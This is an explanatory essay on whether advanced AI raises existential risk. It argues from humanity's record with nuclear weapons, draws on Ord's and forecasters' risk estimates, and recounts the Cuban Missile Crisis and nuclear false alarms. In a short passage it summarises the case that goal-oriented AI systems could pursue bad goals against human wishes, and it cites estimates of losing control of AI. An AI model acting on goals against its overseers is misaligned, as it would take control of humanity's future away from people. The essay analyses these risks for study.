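# Does developing advanced AI increase existential risk? The argument from humanity's record with powerful technology

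## What is the argument, and what would it mean for AI to increase existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. One argument that artificial intelligence will raise this risk is based on history, not on a theory of how AI systems go wrong. In the twentieth century, people gained the technology to destroy themselves, and they have not handled it reliably. Advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, including research, would give the same people far more power in a short time. This would probably increase the total risk, which is the probability of an existential catastrophe from any cause over a stated period.

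Philosophers and scientists have made versions of this argument since the 1920s, first about science in general, then about nuclear weapons, and recently about AI.

### Existential risks and lesser catastrophes

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts three kinds of outcome as existential: extinction, a permanent worldwide collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia with no way out. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, he gave examples of the last two: a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors' descendants remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and can never be removed. Ord doesn't count a new dark age as existential, however terrible, if humanity could eventually recover from it.

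The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to whether a disaster is existential. On one common definition, a global catastrophe is a disaster that kills at least a tenth of the people then alive. Ord said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020) that the Black Death may have met that standard. It killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, but civilisation there did not collapse. He also guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war, though he stresses that nobody knows. Humanity's record contains smaller disasters and near misses but no existential catastrophe, so anyone who argues from it has to explain why these events bear on the far larger case.

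Natural risk is existential risk from processes that humans do not cause, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Human-made, or anthropogenic, risk comes from human action or technology. According to Ord, human-made risk overtook natural risk with the detonation of the first atomic bomb.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself.
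2. Humanity uses that power unreliably.
3. The effect is visible in the risks of today, most of which are human-made.
4. Advanced AI would add much more power, quickly, without an equal gain in reliability.
5. So advanced AI will probably raise existential risk.

Reliable use here means holding a dangerous power without accident, misuse, failed coordination or neglect of slow harm. People can fail at this without being wicked or stupid. They don't emit carbon in order to change the climate, and neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

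The third premise is evidence for the two before it, but it supports them unequally. The fact that most risk is human-made shows that humanity has the power, but not that it uses the power badly, which we can judge only from its conduct. Natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes are so low that even a species that took fairly good care of its nuclear weapons might still create most of the risk it faces.

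The earlier premises concern the past, and only the fourth applies the argument to AI. People often leave it unstated, since "we have handled power badly, so more power will make things worse" sounds complete without it. The fourth premise combines three claims: that AI will bring a great deal of dangerous power, that this power will arrive faster than institutions can adapt, and that people will not become correspondingly better at handling it. The third claim is the most open to dispute. A bomb does not improve its owner's judgement, but an AI system that can do research might help its owners foresee dangers and guard against them. If it helped enough, someone could accept every premise about history and still reject the conclusion.

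Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only probable. The argument is an induction from humanity's record with powerful technology, and AI can differ from earlier technologies in ways that matter.

### From Icarus to AI

*Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1924), a paper the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane had read at Cambridge the year before, drew an attractive picture of what scientific discovery might do for human happiness. Bertrand Russell replied in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), arguing mainly that science changes what people can do but leaves their passions as they were. He compared people to dogs, which overeat because they inherited the fierce hunger that wolves need to survive when food is hard to find. People likewise carry instincts for power and rivalry into an industrial world that lets them indulge those instincts on a vast scale. "Science has not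 given men more self-control, more kindliness", he wrote, and he concluded that it threatened to destroy civilisation. His only hope was that one group, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and that its rule might grow into an orderly world government. In his last sentence, he wondered whether collapse would not be preferable.

For Russell, then, the fault lay mainly in human motives. Three decades later, the mathematician John von Neumann argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that the danger came from the world's limited size and political divisions, not from accidents or human errors. Since the eighteenth century, he argued, industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. Faster machines did not quicken human reactions, so people used the extra speed to run larger operations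 in the same time. By the 1950s those operations had nearly reached the size of the Earth, and there was no further room to spread. For the weapons he expected by 1980, von Neumann wrote, "the globe is dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable". In a later passage, reprinted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he also blamed "the rapidity of progress". If he was right, a world of decent and careful leaders could still be in danger because of how it is divided up. His diagnosis points to a different cure from Russell's, although both men would accept the second premise as worded above.

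The current form of the contrast between power and wisdom comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter in the 1980s. Ord credits him with the framing and quotes his remark that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) also draws out a hopeful side, which is that the technology that first allowed a species to wipe itself out also first allowed it to travel to other planets.

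In his version of the argument, Ord uses "wisdom" to mean humanity's ability to make good decisions about its own future, and he judges humanity as one might judge a person. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, so on the scale of an eighty-year life humanity is sixteen. Governments seldom look more than two elections ahead, which Ord reckons is like the sixteen-year-old planning for the next eight hours and staking the rest of their life on them. The comparison proves little by itself, because a species has no single mind that could be prudent or rash. Ord accepts that much of the problem is disunity, and he thinks humanity's survival would not be hard to secure if one decision-maker were in charge.

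He also qualifies the argument in ways that people who repeat it tend to omit. He denies that extinction is the inevitable result of scientific progress, or even the most likely one. He thinks humanity will probably survive, because human action can prevent what human action causes. He blames a lack of wisdom more than an excess of technology, and points out that without technology, natural disasters would eventually destroy humanity. There is some tension between his remedy and his diagnosis, since he recommends better institutions, especially for cooperation between countries, but poor cooperation between countries is a large part of the problem he describes. Still, a weakness can be hard to fix without being permanent, and the argument requires only that humanity's reliability will grow more slowly than its power, not that it cannot grow at all.

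People have given such warnings for a century without the catastrophe happening, which is some reason to be suspicious of them. Ord grants that people who predict the end of progress have a poor record. Survival is evidence against the view that destruction was likely within a few decades, but it is much weaker evidence against a modest estimate. Ord puts the existential risk over the twentieth century at about one in a hundred, and a world facing that risk would survive the century ninety-nine times in a hundred.

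Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, applies the argument to AI in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The title comes from a scene in the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer would like to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence. Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it is deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it. This is more cautious than the second premise, since Amodei calls humanity's maturity doubtful, while Ord says it is lacking.

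Amodei describes the power more specifically than his predecessors do. He imagines an AI system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of fifty million such geniuses suddenly appears. In January 2026 he thought such AI might be as little as one or two years away. If he is even roughly right, the fourth premise is correct about the size and speed of the new power. On reliability, he argues that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very difficult to restrain its development at all. He still says humanity's odds are good if it acts decisively and carefully.

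### An increase compared with what?

"AI increases existential risk" is a comparison, and its truth can depend on what stands on the other side.

One possible comparison is with a world that never builds advanced AI. This would isolate AI's effect on the risk most clearly, but few of the people involved think anyone could choose such a world. Amodei calls stopping, or even substantially slowing, the technology "fundamentally untenable", because other companies and then authoritarian countries would carry on. He runs a company that sells AI, so readers may discount his view, but Ord said something similar about technology in general in 2020 and advised people worried about existential risk not to spend their efforts on slowing it. Existential risk also includes the loss of humanity's potential, not only its extinction, so a world that gave up AI for ever, and with it much of what it might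 have achieved, could not count as wholly safe.

A second candidate is a world that builds advanced AI later. This comparison matters more for policy, since Amodei thinks democracies could gain a few years by denying chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, and use them to build AI more carefully. Delay helps if people use the time to become more reliable, but in the meantime the world remains exposed to other dangers without whatever protection AI might have given.

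The remaining possible baseline is today's level of risk, which is the easiest to picture but the most misleading. Ord expects risk to rise from century to century as technology advances, unless humanity makes serious efforts to protect itself, and he names engineered pandemics among the reasons. Risk in 2050 could therefore be higher than it is today even if AI had contributed nothing, or had made it lower than it would otherwise have been. The historical evidence compares human-made risk before 1945, when it was small, with the larger risk since. The conclusion about AI is best read as comparing risk with and without AI over the same years. Drawing that conclusion from the historical evidence requires assuming that the rest of the world would have gone on much the same.

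The period also matters, because some risks build up over time while others arise only once. A state risk grows for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous situation. For example, Ord describes American and Russian missiles on high alert as ready to launch in ten minutes, and every year in that condition adds another year's chance of an accidental launch. A transition risk, which some authors call a step risk, arises once, as humanity passes through a change. The possibility that people lose control of the first AI systems more capable than themselves is a transition risk if those who come through it have solved the problem for good. In a question to Ord, Fitch said that humanity needs to address state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks at a pace it can sustain.

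Some invented numbers show how the two interact. Suppose the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given survival so far, is 0.2% a year without AI. Suppose also that advanced AI brings a one-time transition risk of 5% at the start and then halves the hazard rate to 0.1% a year. After *n* years, the total risk is 1 − 0.998ⁿ without AI and 1 − 0.95 × 0.999ⁿ with it.

| Period | Total risk without AI | Total risk with AI |
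|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| 50 years | 9.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 years | 18.1% | 14.0% |

With these figures, AI nearly triples the risk over a decade but lowers it over a century, and the risk with and without AI is equal at about 51 years. Two people could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether AI "increases existential risk" because they are using different periods. The century result would reverse if AI left the world with a higher hazard rate, for example by permanently putting dangerous weapons within reach of more people. The gap would then widen over longer periods.

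Amodei describes a test that humanity passes or fails, which suggests a temporary period of risk. But nuclear weapons have remained a danger ever since their invention, so the record suggests a more lasting one. Anyone who makes the argument should therefore say whether the risk AI adds would eventually pass or persist.

### Two neighbouring questions

Much of the debate about AI concerns a different argument, that AI systems will pursue goals of their own. AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?* sets out its steps: some advanced systems will very likely be goal-oriented; their combined goals may be bad; they will likely have the power to achieve those goals against human wishes; so there is some chance that the future goes against humanity's long-run welfare. A critic can attack this argument by denying that training produces such goals, but that objection doesn't address the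 argument from humanity's record. A perfectly obedient system would still give great power to whoever controls it. Only one of Amodei's five kinds of risk concerns the AI's own aims. The others are misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very rapid change.

The two arguments overlap. If a company loses control of a system it built, that is an accident with a dangerous technology, and it belongs in the record of unreliable use. But the argument from the record doesn't estimate how likely that accident is. It is closer to the argument from large impacts, which AI Impacts lists separately and which treats the size of AI's effects as a sign of danger. A weakness of arguments this general is that they also apply to other technologies. AI Impacts remarks that one such argument, about the speed of change, seems to support concern about a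 wide range of technologies, "which may be correct". Likewise, unless something sets AI apart, the argument from the record applies equally to any invention that greatly extends what people can do.

Whether AI raises existential risk is also a separate question from whether the benefits justify building it. Ord told Fitch that the overall benefits of technology have far exceeded its everyday risks, and that his book does not claim that new technologies are bad on balance. He thinks we still don't know how to deal with the small chance of a very severe outcome, because there have been too few generations of rapid progress to learn what the rare events look like. Someone might accept that AI adds a percentage point of existential risk and still want it for the diseases it could cure, while someone else might think it adds none and oppose it because of what it will do to employment. Settling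 either dispute requires deciding how much the lives of future generations weigh against those of people alive now, and we can't determine that from humanity's record with powerful technology.

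## Is most existential risk today caused by humans?

The third premise of the argument compares natural risk with human-made risk, but the evidence about natural risk is much stronger. Humans have survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease throughout their history, which limits how high natural risk could be. Human-made risk on its present scale goes back only to 1945. Estimates of it therefore rely mostly on judgement, much of it about the danger from technologies that nobody has built yet, above all advanced AI.

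This could make the argument circular. The premise is supposed to draw on humanity's record to support a conclusion about AI. If human-made risk exceeds natural risk only because forecasters already expect AI to be dangerous, the premise assumes that conclusion.

### A ceiling on natural risk

Nobody can measure how often humans go extinct, since it has never happened. Adding up the probabilities of known natural hazards might miss one that nobody has thought of. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by starting from how long humanity has survived.

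If all natural causes together bring extinction at an annual rate *m*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is exp(−*mt*). Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 200,000 years old. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so a rate that high is almost impossible to believe. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, which makes the rate unlikely but not absurd. Using an earlier date for humanity's origin lowers these upper limits on the extinction rate.

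| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual rate that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long | Annual rate that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Emergence of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

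The risk doesn't have to be constant, because the same calculation gives a ceiling on the average rate over the period. If the rate were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving. The chance that the rate really is that high need not be one in ten, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. The true rate could be far below these ceilings.

The comparison depends heavily on which row is used. The *Homo sapiens* rate of 1 in 87,000 a year is about 1 in 870 a century, slightly more than the 1 in 1,000 existential risk that Ord assigns to nuclear war over the next hundred years. The record of *Homo sapiens* alone is therefore too short to show that nuclear weapons are more dangerous than nature. The record of the whole genus gives about 1 in 8,700 a century, close to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for total natural risk. But several species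 of *Homo* died out during those two million years, and a genus is more likely to survive than a single species.

Other evidence also suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that the typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The highest estimate they collect for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years of a species' existence. All three figures imply an extinction risk of between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 a century. Modern humans should be safer than most mammals because they are numerous, widespread and able to eat almost anything. Mass extinctions are also rare, occurring about once every thirty million years even on a generous count of eighteen in the past 541 million years.

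Most volcanic eruptions that throw out more than a thousand cubic kilometres of material would not come close to killing everyone, although by one estimate they happen every 17,000 years. Toba, the most severe eruption of the last two million years, happened about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

### Could survivorship explain the long record?

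People can ask how long humanity has lasted only if their ancestors survived. If a species like ours always needed 200,000 years to develop science, its scientists would always find that it had survived at least that long, however dangerous those years had been. They could therefore learn nothing about the danger from how long the species had survived.

To test how much this matters, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add a second event to their model, the moment when people become able to study their own past, and count only the histories in which it comes before extinction. In the simplest version, this event has a constant chance of happening each year. A smaller chance produces a greater distortion, but the distortion never raises the likelihood of an extinction rate *m* by a factor of more than 1 + *mt*. At that limit, the one-in-ten ceiling rises from 1 in 87,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000,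 and the one-in-a-million ceiling from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

The effect is small because, in a very dangerous world, the lineages lucky enough to develop science would mostly do so early. Suppose natural disasters ended the typical human lineage within a thousand years, while science took a million years to appear on average. A few lineages would still develop science, but nearly all of them would do so in their first few thousand years, since hardly any would last longer. Their scientists would therefore find that their lineage had a short history, whereas ours has a long one.

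The ceiling on the extinction rate fails only if science cannot develop early. In the most extreme version of the model, science takes a fixed time to develop, and if that time is about 195,000 years, our survival is no evidence of safety. The authors find this hard to believe, with good reason. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is below 1 in 200 million. It would be odd to accept that much luck but deny that any group of humans could have been lucky enough to invent writing and science early. Humans in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before this became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Art is much less advanced than carbon dating, but the gap suggests that cultural development doesn't follow a fixed timetable.

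### Natural hazards in a fragile civilisation

A more serious weakness is that the people who survived all this time lived very differently from people today. A solar storm would not have harmed a Stone Age forager. The storm of 1859 disrupted the telegraph, and one of similar size now could damage power grids and satellites across the world. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years. A disease that might once have killed only an isolated group, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread by air travel. Small asteroids can explode with the force of a nuclear weapon, and at least seven collisions between 1990 and 2018 prompted some kind of military reaction.

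Existential risk also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 of humanity's 200,000 years. Using 10,000 years in the formula gives a one-in-ten ceiling of about 2.3% a century for natural disasters that would end civilisation everywhere, more than two hundred times Ord's figure for natural risk. Whether survivors would rebuild is a separate and largely unstudied question. If they nearly always would, the relevant ceiling is the one on extinction, but natural risk could be well above 1 in 10,000 if they often failed to.

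This objection weakens the ceiling on natural risk more than it weakens the premise that humans cause most existential risk today. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if modern conditions raise the risk from a natural hazard to more than double its old ceiling, those conditions account for most of the resulting risk. They would have to multiply the danger of a natural disease at least fourteenfold for it to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. Similarly, if a misidentified asteroid set off a nuclear war, human-made weapons would be a necessary part of the cause.

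Still, a society that depends on an electrical grid that a solar storm could destroy has made itself easier to harm, and may have neglected a known danger, but it hasn't acquired a means of destroying itself. Such cases support the claim that humans contribute to most of the risk much more strongly than the claim that humanity has handled great power badly.

### Why survival since 1945 proves so little

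The same formula is almost useless for human-made risk. Eighty-one years have passed since the first atomic bomb. If the risk of extinction had been about 2.8% a year, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving them. Sustained for a century, that risk would bring a 94% chance of extinction. At this level of confidence, survival since 1945 is therefore consistent with either a trivial risk or one this high. Humanity would have to survive 200,000 years with nuclear weapons before the formula gave an upper limit as low as the one it already gives *Homo sapiens* for natural risk.

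However, a high upper bound on the risk is not evidence that the risk is high. Eighty-one years without a catastrophe is what one would expect if the risk were zero. To show that human-made risk is larger than natural risk, one must estimate it in another way.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an illustrative estimate for nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. They assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests for years. On Kennedy's lower figure, the risk of extinction in 1962 was about 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious ceiling on annual natural risk. That year was exceptionally dangerous, but even if every other year since 1945 had carried no risk, the average would be about 1 in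 2,400 per century, roughly four times Ord's figure for natural risk. The main weakness is the assumed one-in-a-thousand chance, because the results change in proportion to it.

### Estimates by cause

The best-known estimates are in Ord's *The Precipice*, which gives the chance that each cause will bring about an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
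|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risk** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
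| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| **All human-made risk** | **1 in 6** |
| **Total risk** | **1 in 6** |

"Unaligned" AI has goals that conflict with humanity's. The last separate entry, "other human-made risks", includes permanent dystopia, nanotechnology, extreme physics experiments and microbes brought back from other planets. It also includes aliens, though that risk is not obviously human-made. Ord excludes natural pandemics from his total for natural risks because modern travel and farming have changed how diseases arise and spread.

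He presents the numbers as rough orders of magnitude that could easily be three times too high or too low. They allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. He thinks the total would be about twice as high if humanity took no serious action.

Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that he sees about a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity would remain in charge of its future if they did. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives his 1 in 10 estimate of existential risk from AI. He also argued that natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing the host is at most a by-product, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult may design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible. He thinks scientists who make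 viruses more dangerous for research add little to the risk, because their products are too similar to wild strains to kill everyone.

That explains why engineered diseases should be more dangerous than natural ones, but not why the chance should be 1 in 30 rather than, say, 1 in 3,000. *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts critical of high estimates, argues that Ord gives too little support for this number and for his 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. It also notes that earlier estimates of biological risk by Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie were often orders of magnitude lower than those of leading effective altruists, but lacked credible support too.

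In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judges that the risk from climate change has fallen and the risk from nuclear war has risen, while developments in pandemics and AI have raised risk in some ways and lowered it in others. He gives no new estimates because his old ones were rounded and he thinks none has changed very much. As reasons for the higher nuclear risk, he cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching expiration in February 2026 of New START (the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals), and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction.

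A larger group, of 169 forecasters, made estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. They worked through several stages, with incentives to forecast carefully and to persuade one another (Karger and colleagues, *Forecasting existential risks*, 2023). Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions. The institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

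These figures are not directly comparable with Ord's because they cover only extinction by 2100, while his cover a full century and include permanent collapse and dystopia. These differences explain some of the gap between his 1 in 6 and the experts' 6%, but probably not enough to account for the superforecasters' 1%.

The tournament was also meant to get the two groups to agree. *The Extinction Tournament*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the hope that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good consensus estimates. But Karger and colleagues found hardly any convergence. It is hard to know which group to trust, because the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody can have a track record of predicting extinction.

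### Taking AI out of the total

Ord's estimate of human-made risk, including AI, is well over a thousand times his estimate of natural risk. An argument about whether AI is dangerous shouldn't use that ratio, because AI is the largest entry in the table and someone who doubts that AI is dangerous will also doubt that entry.

If the human-made causes other than AI are independent, multiplying the chances of escaping each gives about a 91% chance of escaping them all. Human-made risk without AI is therefore about 9% a century, still some 900 times natural risk. The tournament forecasts are lower, but they also put human-made risk without AI well above natural risk. Taking out AI leaves roughly 3% for the experts and 0.6% for the superforecasters. These figures are approximate because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another, so medians don't subtract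 exactly. Natural hazards at the ceiling set by the record of the genus *Homo* would add only about 0.009% over the same years. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, which averages tournament forecasts by a different method and leaves out the zeros, finds that AI makes up about 40% of the total, so more than half would remain without it.

The premise therefore doesn't depend on AI. But much of the 9% that remains in Ord's table comes from technology that people don't have yet. Nearly all of that 9% is from engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and the mixed bag of other risks. Engineered pandemics are partly a present danger, since laboratories can already alter viruses and states have run large biological weapons programmes. Most of the 1 in 30 that Ord gives them, though, concerns what people will be able to make later in the century. The unforeseen risks lie entirely in the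 future, since no one can describe them yet.

Ord expects new technologies to bring new dangers partly because earlier technologies did, which is the same inference the argument makes about AI. Citing his 9% as evidence for that inference would count the same reasoning twice. A similar doubt applies to other forecasts. An informal survey of risk researchers in 2008 put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%, with emerging or future technology again responsible for most of it. The survey took place at the Oxford institute where Ord later wrote his book, so its closeness to his total may reflect shared assumptions more than independent confirmation.

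### The dangers already here

That leaves nuclear weapons, climate change and other environmental damage. Ord puts their combined risk over the century at about 0.3%, which is less than a fiftieth of his total but still thirty times his estimate for natural risks. This comparison with natural risks best fits an argument from humanity's record, because it includes only things people have already done or built.

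But each of these numbers is a guess of 1 in 1,000, and there are doubts about whether any of the three could cause extinction. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but perhaps three billion people would survive. Reisner and colleagues modelled a nuclear exchange in 2019 and expected less soot and a milder effect on the climate. Ord himself says there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, and no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation.

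The case for a climate catastrophe on this scale has also weakened. In 2019 Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cited a rough, ten-year-old suggestion of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for people. Since then emissions have stayed well below the worst of the standard scenarios, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. As Ord notes, human action helped keep emissions lower than they would have been, whereas the narrower range reflects a discovery that the danger was never as great as people had feared.

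Extreme outcomes remain possible. One climate model suggests that very high concentrations of carbon dioxide could break up the low clouds that cool the Earth, adding another 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had neglected the worst cases of climate change. The dangers might also combine, since a world recovering from nuclear war would struggle to deal with a pandemic. Nobody has shown how other environmental damage, such as the loss of species and the exhaustion of resources, could directly cause human extinction. Ord treats such damage as a source of threats that science doesn't yet understand.

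Ord would have to have overestimated present human-made risk by a factor of thirty for it to be as low as his estimate of natural risk. That is ten times the margin of error he allows himself, but an error that large is possible when the estimates are guesses that lack a known mechanism. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports a fifth-percentile forecast of about 1 in 11 million a year for extinction from nuclear war, which is only a tenth of Ord's estimate of natural risk. Anyone who accepts that forecast, and rates the other present dangers as low, can reasonably deny that most existential risk today is human-made.

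But they would have to apply the same standard to natural risks. Nearly all of Ord's natural risk comes from supervolcanoes, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could kill everyone. If only dangers with a demonstrated route to extinction count, supervolcanoes are excluded along with nuclear weapons, and the remaining natural risk is mainly the 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids and comets. A stricter standard therefore lowers the estimates for both natural and human-made risk. Human-made risk is probably still larger, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

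The doubts are a bigger problem for the first premise, that technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself. People can certainly kill billions of one another, but we don't know whether they can yet destroy humanity. The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023, and Ord expects the number to rise again. Present evidence supports only a weaker version of the premise, that technology has given humanity the power to run some risk of destroying itself.

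## How reliably has humanity handled technologies that could destroy it?

The argument's second premise, that humanity uses its power unreliably, has to be judged by how people have behaved, and that evidence must be able to count against the premise. Anyone who treats every mishap as proof of unreliability and every success as luck will find the premise true whatever happened.

Reliable use can fail in four ways. In an accident, a technology does harm that nobody in charge intended, as when a false alarm starts a war or a virus leaks from a laboratory. Misuse is deliberate, and includes secretly preparing for mass killing as well as carrying it out. Coordination fails when several parties would all be safer under an agreement but can't reach one, or don't trust one another to keep it. People neglect slow harm when they know damage is building up and leave it for others to fix later. The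 record could also show the opposite of each failure, such as errors that checks caught, weapons that their owners never fired, treaties that governments kept, and pollution that they stopped in time.

The acceptable failure rate depends on the stakes. An institution with a 1% chance of disaster each year has a 63% chance of at least one disaster over a century. That might be acceptable for burst pipes, but not for nuclear war. A record with few failures can therefore still support the premise.

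### The Cuban Missile Crisis and submarine B-59

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, within range of the mainland United States. The United States blockaded the island, drew up plans to invade it and put its nuclear forces on their second-highest level of alert. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, finds it sobering that President Kennedy chose to begin the confrontation believing the chance of war was at least one in three, even if those odds were too pessimistic.

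The Soviet Union had also sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy didn't know about. On 27 October American ships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to force it to the surface. According to Ord, the temperature on board was at least 45°C, men were fainting from carbon dioxide, and the crew had no radio contact and couldn't tell whether war had started. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to fire it. But a more senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, happened to be on B-59, so the captain needed his consent too, and Arkhipov refused.

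The evidence for this scene is weak and relies heavily on Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, calls his description of the captain's order controversial. Arkhipov seems to have spoken publicly about the incident only once, in Moscow in 1997, in a talk that the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. In his account, the danger came after the submarine had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 rounds. The captain, Savitsky, was blinded and shocked and could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said that Savitsky might have dived on instinct and never learned that the planes were firing past the submarine, not at it. Arkhipov left out his own part and referred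 to nuclear weapons only when mentioning a newspaper headline. He had a reason to say little, since he thought journalists were using the story to discredit the Soviet armed forces.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, gave a third version in 2012. In his account, Savitsky believed that war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Neither Ketov nor the crew members who support this account saw the exchange on the tower. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that the warhead needed some preparation before the crew could fire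 it.

One man's refusal may have been all that stopped B-59 from launching a nuclear weapon, or its captain may have panicked for a few minutes and given an order that nobody carried out. The second account, Ketov's, is less dramatic but no more reassuring, because a blocked stairway delayed the order, rather than any rule about who had to agree.

In all the versions, coordination failed. Three days earlier, the US Navy had set out a procedure for signalling a submarine to surface with four or five harmless explosions. The State Department passed this on to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine captains later said they never received it. They did have spoken instructions to use their nuclear torpedoes if the Americans attacked and holed the hull.

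### False alarms

In the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list thirteen occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they believe nuclear weapons were nearly used. Five involved escalating conflicts, two of them between India and Pakistan. Several of the others began when equipment malfunctioned or people misread events.

In November 1979, a training tape made computers at NORAD, which watches for missile attacks on North America, show a Soviet attack that wasn't happening. A separate radar check exposed the error, according to *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016). Seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the system was wrong and reported a malfunction.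 In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

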